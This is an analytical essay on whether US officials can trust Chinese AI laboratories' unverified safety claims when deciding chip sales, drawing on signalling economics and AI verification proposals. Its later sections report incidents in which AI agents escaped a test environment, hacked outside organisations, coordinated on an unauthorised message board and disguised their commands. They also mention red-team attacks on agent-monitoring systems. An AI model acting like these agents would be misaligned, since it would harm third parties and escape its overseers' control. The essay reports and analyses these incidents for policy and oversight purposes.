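Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a speaker who wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point, can still reveal which of several ranges the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem. Suppose a laboratory's care can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the laboratory would like the official to overestimate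 it by 0.1. Under the simple assumptions that Wolitzky uses for teaching, the laboratory can credibly convey only whether its care is below or above 0.3. The official then estimates its care at 0.15 if it says "below" and 0.65 if it says "above". A laboratory at exactly 0.3 would like her to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so no laboratory gains by lying. If laboratories wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, she could learn nothing from their claims.

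The same laboratory may therefore be believable on one subject and not on another. If it warned American companies that its agents had found a way out of a widely used test environment, it would gain little by lying, because it would be admitting its own problem. It might also be believable when it compares its own models. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one of them but doesn't care which. The seller can honestly say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A laboratory that didn't mind which of its two planned models got the chips could likewise tell the official which one worried it more, even though she would learn nothing from its claim that both were safe.

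A company that makes a false pledge risks exposure, and Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than cheap-talk theory predicts. Both points suggest that a safety pledge is slightly informative. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) adds a channel in which lying is penalized to Crawford and Sobel's model, and finds that the result is almost identical to pure cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. When few insiders can safely speak and foreigners cannot inspect the company, a Chinese company's pledge to a foreign audience is probably close to pure cheap talk.

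### Signals that cost more to fake

A claim is better evidence if making it would cost a careless laboratory more than a careful one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with education. In its example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs the productive worker a half and the unproductive worker 1, and it teaches neither of them anything useful.

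Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would get without it. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 and would keep only 0.5, so he takes the 1 instead. The employer can then tell them apart by education alone. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work.

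If education cost both workers the same, employers could not use it to tell them apart. Spence found that everyone might still buy it because employers demanded it. Published safety frameworks could end up the same way, since a careless company can have a good one written for about the same price as a careful company. Detailed test logs are a better signal, because a careful company already has them, while a careless one would have to run the tests or forge the records.

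The difference in cost also has to come from how careful the developers are. A large company can produce documentation more cheaply than a small one, so a long safety report may be better evidence of the company's size than of its care. Spence makes a similar point about education, which might distinguish good workers in some jobs but not others.

There may also be no suitable signal. If Spence's workers could buy only one unit of education or three, unproductive workers would buy one unit too, and three would cost productive workers more than they gained from the higher wage. A Chinese laboratory may be in that position if it has to choose between issuing a press release and opening its servers to foreign inspectors. Any company can issue a press release, while an inspection might expose even a careful company's trade secrets and damage its relations with Beijing.

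### When silence is bad news

The official might reason that a careful laboratory would want to prove it is careful, so one that offers no proof is probably careless. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) makes this kind of argument with boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and can print a number on the label for free, but he can't lie, because the buyer will count them. If a box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have printed "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

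In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The argument works only if communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. A laboratory in a rival state meets neither condition very well. Publishing test results can give away trade secrets, and the official doesn't know whether the laboratory has results or whether its government would let it publish them. Milgrom suggested a way to model a salesman who might or might not have more facts, but did not pursue it.

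Suppose that half of all laboratories are careful, and that any laboratory can invite an inspector who never makes a mistake. The careful ones invite her and the careless ones don't, so every silent laboratory is careless, as Grossman's argument predicts. Now suppose the government bars half of the laboratories from inviting anyone, regardless of how careful they are. A third of the silent laboratories are then careful. If it bars nine in ten, about 47% of the silent ones are careful, so the official learns almost nothing from their silence.

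Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension. The more rivalry prevents laboratories from sending evidence, the less the official can infer about a laboratory that sends none. The lack of evidence would be much more worrying if Beijing had approved an inspection and the laboratory had refused it.

Grossman also considered goods whose quality is too expensive to check. Buyers then treat all sellers alike, unless sellers can offer a warranty. A full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss if the product fails, so she no longer needs to know how good it is. No laboratory could offer such a warranty against a catastrophe, because it couldn't pay for the damage, and it is hard to see which court would make a Chinese company compensate American victims.

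### What governments have reason to hide

Governments have their own reasons to mislead each other. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state expects 50 from a war and the weaker one expects 30, so both would do better than war under any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

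Fearon argued that states may fight because each has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each can gain by misrepresenting it. A weak state would also claim to be strong, so the claim alone is little evidence of strength. A government that wants chips for its industry has a similar reason to exaggerate how careful its AI laboratories are.

A state may also have a reason to hide good safety practice, so its silence should not be treated as an admission of bad practice. Fearon pointed out that a state might keep its real strengths secret because an opponent who knew about them could prepare. The results of a hacking test show how well a model hacks, so a state might refuse to share them even if they also showed that the laboratory had tested the model carefully.

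Fearon treated the difficulty of making binding promises as a separate cause of war. Two states that know everything about each other can still fail to settle because one expects the other to break the agreement later. An order from Beijing to strip a model's safeguards after the chips had arrived would be this kind of problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The official believes the laboratory is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful laboratory has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 5%, so her starting estimate is 3%.

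Suppose that 95% of careful laboratories make a safety pledge and 85% of careless ones do too. Out of 100 laboratories of each kind, 180 make the pledge and 95 of those are careful, which is about 53%. The official can update her estimate in the same way if an inspector visits the laboratory. Careful laboratories pass the inspection 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. Each row of the table starts again from even odds:

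| What the official learns | Chance that the laboratory is careful | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 3.0% |
| It made a pledge | 53% | 2.9% |
| It made no pledge | 25% | 4.0% |
| It passed an inspection | 82% | 1.7% |
| It failed an inspection | 11% | 4.6% |

The pledge lowers the estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point, because a careful laboratory is about 1.1 times as likely to make it as a careless one. A pass lowers the estimate much more, because a careful laboratory is 4.5 times as likely to pass. On these numbers, premise 2 is right. Making no pledge would raise the estimate noticeably, because few laboratories fail to make one.

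Premise 4 is weaker. The official's estimate was 3% before anyone mentioned an inspection, and it is still 3% if no inspection takes place. The missing inspection does not add 1.3 percentage points of risk, even though a pass would have lowered the estimate to 1.7%, because the laboratory might have failed. She should expect a pass with 55% probability and a failure with 45%, and the two resulting estimates, weighted by those probabilities, average exactly 3%. Wolitzky notes that this holds in general. If somebody updates her beliefs correctly, the beliefs she expects to have after seeing the evidence must average out to the beliefs she has now.

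The lack of inspections makes it harder to tell laboratories apart. If inspectors visited every laboratory, the official's risk estimates would average about 2.0% for the careful ones and about 4.0% for the careless ones. Without inspections, she estimates 3% for all of them. She therefore overestimates the risk from careful laboratories and underestimates it from careless ones, but her average estimate stays the same.

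### What else would make unconfirmed laboratories riskier

The official needs another premise to conclude that a laboratory is riskier because its promise is unconfirmed. She could start with a more pessimistic assumption, for example that 80% of Chinese laboratories are careless. Her estimate would then start at 4.2%, and a pass would lower it only to 2.9%. This is reasonable if she has evidence of poor practice, such as DeepSeek's release of a model that was still vulnerable to an old public jailbreak. But then her estimate is higher because of that evidence, not because of the lack of an inspection.

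If an official assumes that laboratories are careless because they are Chinese, she is relying on what Spence calls an index, a term he took from the political scientist Robert Jervis. An index is a visible trait that its owner cannot change, such as nationality, one of Spence's examples. It can be informative if it is correlated with carelessness. But Spence warned that mistaken beliefs about a group can survive indefinitely when they drive the group out of the market, because employers never see how its members would have performed. Similarly, an official who refuses every Chinese laboratory would never learn what they would have done with the chips, although she could still learn something from the models they publish.

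She might instead dislike unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described this attitude in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to pick, even though they have no reason to think that colour is rarer in the second. An official with this attitude might think that between 20% and 80% of Chinese laboratories are careful and, to be cautious, act as if the figure were 20%. She then reaches the same 4.2% as the pessimist, though she doesn't believe that most of the laboratories are careless.

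She doesn't know the odds if she refuses to sell, either. A refusal might push the laboratory towards Chinese chips and end whatever contact Americans have with it. If she dislikes unknown odds, she has reason to be as cautious about refusing as about selling.

A worst-case rule goes further and treats every unconfirmed laboratory as careless, which puts the risk at 5%. The rule is easiest to defend when the damage would be irreversible and refusing would do little harm. But a careless laboratory passes the inspection one time in five, so a pass doesn't rule out carelessness and the estimate stays at 5%. Under a strict version of the rule, no inspection that can pass a careless laboratory would lower the estimate, and an uninspected American laboratory would have to be treated as careless too. If the official would lower her estimate after a pass, she is following a milder rule and would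 need to explain how much doubt she accepts.

Finally, developers may take less care when nobody is watching, which would raise the actual risk as well as the estimate. If the lack of outside scrutiny led one in five careful laboratories to become careless, the careful share would fall from 50% to 40%, and the average risk would rise to 3.4%. Economists have long studied this problem in employment, where, as Milgrom describes, an employer who cannot see how hard someone works has to reward results instead. Rewarding results works poorly when the harm is rare. In the example, 99% of careful laboratories and 95% of careless ones cause no catastrophe, so a clean record is very weak evidence that a laboratory is careful.

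This is the most plausible of the four premises, because cutting corners saves time and money. But Chinese laboratories already answer to their own regulators and customers, and their staff have good reason to fear an accident. American scrutiny would give them an extra reason to be careful only if something depended on the result. A laboratory would have much more reason to prepare for an inspection if passing could win it a licence than if it expected Washington to refuse because it is Chinese.

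### When the verification gap decides the sale

Even if the official settles on an estimate, the missing inspection may not affect her decision. Suppose she approves a sale whenever the estimated risk is no higher than some limit. If her limit is 4%, she approves the H200s without an inspection, because the estimated risk is 3%. If her limit is 1%, she refuses them even after the laboratory passes an inspection, because the estimated risk is still 1.7%. The missing inspection accounts for a refusal only if her limit is at least 1.7% but below 3%. With a limit of 2%, for example, she refuses the sale without an inspection but would approve it after a pass.

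The gap can also lead her to approve a sale she would regret. At the 4% limit, she approves a laboratory that might have failed an inspection. A failure would have raised the estimate to 4.6% and changed her mind. An advocate of selling chips therefore also has a reason to want verification.

A less accurate inspection could change her decision less often. If careless laboratories passed 60% of the time instead of 20%, a pass would lower her estimate only from 3% to 2.6%. The lack of an inspection would then explain her refusal only if her limit were between those two figures, and most officials who refused without an inspection would also refuse after a pass.

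Her limit depends on what she thinks is at stake. If she regards a catastrophe as 50 times as bad as the sale is good, she should accept a risk of up to one in 50, or 2%. This assumes that refusing removes the risk completely. If the laboratory could rent similar chips abroad, she should count only the risk that the sale adds.

Other risks can make the inspection irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the official also thinks there is a 2% chance that the Chinese state will deliberately use the model to cause a catastrophe, however careful the laboratory is. Her total estimate is then about 5% without an inspection and 3.7% after the laboratory passes one. If her limit is 2%, she refuses in both cases.

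### Whether more information makes rivals safer

In the worked example, each laboratory's level of care is fixed. In a race, though, laboratories may change how careful they are when they learn about each other, and more information does not always make them safer.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines how capable each team is, and each team chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its safety. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In the model, teams that knew nobody's capability, not even their own, were safer than teams that knew only their own or teams that knew everyone's.

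The simplest version of the model has two teams, each of which thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its safety level runs from 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, to 1, which rules it out. If neither team knows anything about capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level the weaker team could win by taking no precautions. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds.

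When the teams are less hostile, however, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied a similar race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that a team that learns it is far ahead or far behind can take more care, while teams that learn they are close together take less. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning.

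Both papers are about knowing how capable a rival is, as with American estimates of how many months Chinese models trail. They do not show that learning how careful a rival is would be dangerous, and the two-team version gives some reason to think it could help. In that version, if the teams know they are equally capable, both drop their safety to zero and disaster is certain. Each would be better off if both took full precautions and had an even chance of winning, but neither can rely on such a deal unless it can see whether the other is keeping it and respond in time if it isn't.

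One-sided openness is less attractive. If a team proved that it would take full precautions whatever happened, an equally capable rival could win by being very slightly less careful. The chance of disaster would be tiny, but the open team would almost certainly lose, so it has little reason to go first.

Laboratories find it hard to show how careful they are without also showing how capable they are, because tests for dangerous capabilities measure both. If inspectors confirmed that a laboratory had run its tests and acted on the results, but did not publish the scores, its rivals would have less reason to speed up.

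## Whether American developers' safety claims are easier to confirm

If premise 3 is right that rivalry prevents access to better evidence, the official in Washington should find an American laboratory's safety claims much easier to confirm than a Chinese one's. The objection is that American companies also assess their own safety.

In a February 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American non-profit that tests frontier models.) Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk was therefore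 very low.

In this case an outside organization, METR, checked the grade and said publicly that it was poorly supported. METR (2026) objected to the survey's size and to how Anthropic had framed it, and thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Nobody outside DeepSeek has published a comparable review of DeepSeek's internal reasoning. But METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have refused to provide the internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees that it gave METR for a similar review in 2025.

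### How three failures became public

A company has more reason to hide an accident than to hide a weak survey, so the incidents of 2026 are a harder test of American openness. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a wave of later admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

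| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | June | Australia received a report in September | About 3 months |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | Up to 4 months |

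The quickest disclosure came from Hugging Face, a victim that noticed the attack. In the other two cases, the news took months to come out. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. During those four days, even an honest answer from OpenAI would not have helped the official, because the company did not know what its agents had done.

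The scale of the Hugging Face attack took longer to emerge. Until late August, the public account involved one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack.

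OpenAI controlled much of this investigation. It chose the period the researchers could examine, and it excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. It first planned a two-day visit, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the third visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. It could redact anything not already public. METR stood by its conclusions, and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to them. But it admitted that it had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

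Even complete access would have left some doubt, because in about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, though only on a small scale.

These three incidents are also a biased sample, because they are ones that became public. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts METR's count at 44 incidents across the major developers. The two counts may use different definitions, and Bonta still has to prove his allegations. But if he is roughly right, OpenAI alone had more incidents than METR had documented across all the major developers.

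### Evidence that a company cannot veto

The lawsuit also matters because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. So far the suit has produced only allegations, but other ways of getting information without a company's consent have already produced facts.

Journalists have checked at least one promise against private conduct. In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all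 its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential material. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

Former employees have spoken too. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, recounts that all three have since criticised the access OpenAI gives evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised in public. These accounts gave the public useful information, but the firings may make other employees more careful about talking to evaluators.

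Congress has mostly asked questions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with an earlier deadline, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the Senate written testimony on the attack, which METR's *Updates* dates to 30 September. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that no federal agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack did so with OpenAI's permission.

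State law is beginning to fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those reports go to officials rather than the public, so the rule resembles China's requirement that companies report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state. Illinois has an audit law, and California's legislature has advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. A compulsory audit is better evidence than a voluntary one because the company can't decline it or drop an auditor for being too critical, but such audits have yet to provide much information.

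The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September, is weaker. It is one page long and voluntary, and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Reuters notes that it lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out. A company could therefore satisfy that measure with a superficial investigation.

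China has counterparts to some of these channels. Concordia AI and CAICT test models, and the state reviews models before release. But China mostly lacks a way for bad news to get out against the wishes of both the company and the government. Many of its laboratories have no whistleblower policy, its press answers to the Communist Party, and its legislature does not hold hostile public inquiries.

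Less evidence gets out of China mainly because of its political system, not its rivalry with the United States. Rivalry keeps out foreign inspectors and limits official exchanges, but the political system closes most other channels for evidence. Chinese engineers and journalists would be no freer to expose a laboratory if the two governments were on excellent terms. Premise 3 is therefore right that less evidence gets out but partly wrong about the cause. An official who accepted this correction would have to be almost as wary of a laboratory in a friendly country with a controlled press.

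When channels for exposing lapses work, the absence of scandal is also stronger evidence that a laboratory is careful. Suppose again that half of all laboratories are careless, and that only careless ones have serious lapses to expose. If American channels expose half of the careless laboratories within a year, an American laboratory with no exposed lapses that year has about a 67% chance of being careful. If Chinese channels expose only one in ten careless laboratories, the same record raises the chance from 50% to 53%. Using the earlier example's risks of 1% for a careful laboratory and 5% for a careless one, the official would estimate the risk at 2.3% for the American laboratory and 2.9% for the Chinese one.

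But OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents that year. Under these assumptions both would count as careless, and she would put them at 5%, well above a Chinese laboratory she had heard nothing about. That is too harsh, since careful laboratories also have accidents. Still, American claims can be easier to check and turn out to be false.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called for governments to require the same of its competitors. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, The Indian Express reports, and their work would include checking whether the company follows its stated safety practices.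 Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

The access that followed varies widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, which have three tiers. OpenAI set out its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Two of its evaluators also published details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

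| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access close to that of internal risk teams; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; limits on which staff they can talk to |
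| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the original promise. The company cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The first large report under the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

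Those conclusions were unflattering to Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this kind of acceleration in the spring. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the trend, so readers cannot check that part of the reasoning. On this subject, the official now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

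OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, and no evaluator can read the internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. More seriously, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

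Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys this year, although the key was for public models and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. But the developer decides what counts as sensitive and which evaluators to invite back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

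Access has nevertheless produced unwelcome findings. Outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new weaknesses in both. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also published an industry-wide risk report that the participating companies had no right to approve. But all of this access is voluntary. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to legally require audits and embedded evaluators, which would remove the company's power to end the arrangement.

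### The view from Beijing

Z.ai's and DeepSeek's claims about how their models behave are easier to check than those of the leading American companies, because anyone can download the Chinese models. The leading American models are closed, so a tester in Beijing can at best send them questions through a service that the developer controls.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects more broadly to who defines the dangers of AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) accepts that frontier models pose real dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, but argues that American institutions write most of the standards for American products. Dong also argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" double as industrial policy by protecting chosen firms and "giving export controls a respectable name". Dong cites Mythos, a model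 that Anthropic first released only to selected institutions, and contends that decisions about who gets such access follow geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

Dong's article does not establish this, because it doesn't compare the safety records of those who got access with the records of those who didn't. A company might also restrict a model simply because it is good at hacking. But the general suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei's plan combines safety cooperation with continued limits on chip exports to China, and his company would benefit from both. However, American and British evaluators have been hard on American companies. The article opens with a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

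Dong applies the same standard to China, and acknowledges that an open safety pledge, however sincere, gives Washington little reassurance without outside verification. Dong proposes to verify first, using repeatable tests by third parties and records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and to let trust follow. This reverses the order that Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University described as China's position. Dong is an academic, and nothing suggests that the Chinese government has changed its position.

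Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. After a major security incident, she expects it to respond as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what happened, according to the summary of her interview on the Trivium China Podcast. She also thinks such an incident could change how Beijing manages open-weight releases. If Beijing restricted them, foreigners would lose their best source of evidence when they most wanted it.

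The comparison is plausible, but it rests on one precedent and fits some incidents better than others. The virus spread abroad, so other countries learned of it whatever Beijing disclosed. Similarly, if Chinese agents broke into a foreign company, the victim might detect them within days, as Hugging Face did, though it could still struggle to find out who was responsible. An incident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory would be much easier to hide, and it is in those cases that Dong's proposal depends on Chinese participation.

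### Three laboratories

Suppose three laboratories each want 10,000 advanced chips. The first is in an allied state, publishes nothing about its testing and turns evaluators away. The second is in China and has let in foreign inspectors, who confirmed its claims. The third is in the United States and is as secretive as the first. If the official is worried about the verification gap, she should worry least about the Chinese laboratory, because it is the only one whose claims have been confirmed.

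If the ally's courts and press have produced nothing about the allied laboratory, that clean record reassures her only a little. The laboratory's silence also counts against it more than a Chinese laboratory's would, because no government is preventing it from inviting an inspector. The argument that a careful seller would prove its quality therefore applies more strongly to it. On this reasoning, she should rate a silent allied laboratory as riskier than a silent Chinese one, unless she has other evidence about the ally.

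Her government has more power over the laboratory at home. It could sue, subpoena documents or pass an audit law, and act on what it found. These powers make the laboratory's safety practice easier to confirm, but until somebody uses them, she knows no more about it than about the ally's.

If the inspected Chinese laboratory had offered the terms that OpenAI gave Apollo, with approved interviewees, no access to internal messages and a right to request redactions, many people in Washington would probably have called the inspection a show. If those terms are too weak to confirm a Chinese company's claims, they can't fully confirm an American company's either. One good answer is that an American company is less able to stage a show because a fired employee or a reporter might expose it, but that means the access to the two companies was not really equal.

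If access were equal in every respect, including protection for employees who speak out, the official would have no reason to trust one laboratory's evidence more because of its nationality. Nationality would still matter, because she can't take a Chinese laboratory to an American court over a bad result, and the laboratory might have to obey the Chinese state. In the earlier example, a pass reduced the risk from the laboratory's own conduct to 1.7%, and fear of deliberate use by the Chinese state added 2 percentage points. Equal access would not reduce those 2 points. A Chinese official could make the same calculation about an American laboratory and Washington.

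## How rival states could inspect each other's AI development

The inspected Chinese laboratory in that comparison is hypothetical, but two research overviews describe what such inspections would require. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three goals for inspectors: locate AI chips, rule out a large training run on the chips they know about, and make sure that safety tests are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could back each other up.

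Both works assume that the inspected state may try hard to cheat, which is the right assumption for rivals. But both works propose designs rather than report trials. RAND, an American research institute, released the Baker paper as a working paper before formal peer review. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments badly want an agreement, which is probably the most doubtful part of their proposal.

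### Checking one rule

An agreement between the United States and China might require any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to go through agreed safety tests before wide release. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know where each country's advanced chips are, whether their list of chips is complete, what the chips have been used for, and whether the developer tested the right model properly.

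The simplest way to locate the chips is to inspect data centres in person. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately because it needs no new technology, but a government would have to let foreigners into its data centres.

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The method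 depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart thought chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. They expected it to work on newly made chips, or on existing ones with a second processor added.

Location checks would help against smuggling, because they could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had moved to China. They would not help against rented compute, because a Chinese company such as Alibaba could train a model on servers in Malaysia without moving any chips.

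Showing that a declaration leaves nothing out is much harder than checking what it lists. Inspectors can count 10,000 chips in one building without learning whether there is a second building. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start with Nvidia's sales records for its chips, though smuggling has already made those records an unreliable guide to where the chips are now. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to factories in China.

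Export controls affect this step in two opposite ways. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping compute in a few countries makes verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as China tries to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American sales records become less informative as China makes more of its own chips.

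No search can prove that a hidden data centre doesn't exist. The official in Washington might think there is a 10% chance that China has one. If a search that would detect it half the time finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If six such searches, each relying on different evidence, all find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 0.2%. But if all six rely on the same evidence, so that they succeed or fail together, her estimate should fall only to about 5%. This is why Baker and colleagues strongly emphasise having layers that are largely independent of each other.

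Inspectors would next have to find out what the declared chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could check samples of it, for example by repeating part of a job on other computers. They would then add up the chip-hours they couldn't account for. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a training run above the limit takes 2 million chip-hours and inspectors can account for 90% of the month's total, the remaining 0.72 million are too few for such a run. After three months, though, the unaccounted hours come to 2.16 million, which is enough. To rule out an undeclared run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for about 97.7% of this site's hours, and more if other sites had gaps too.

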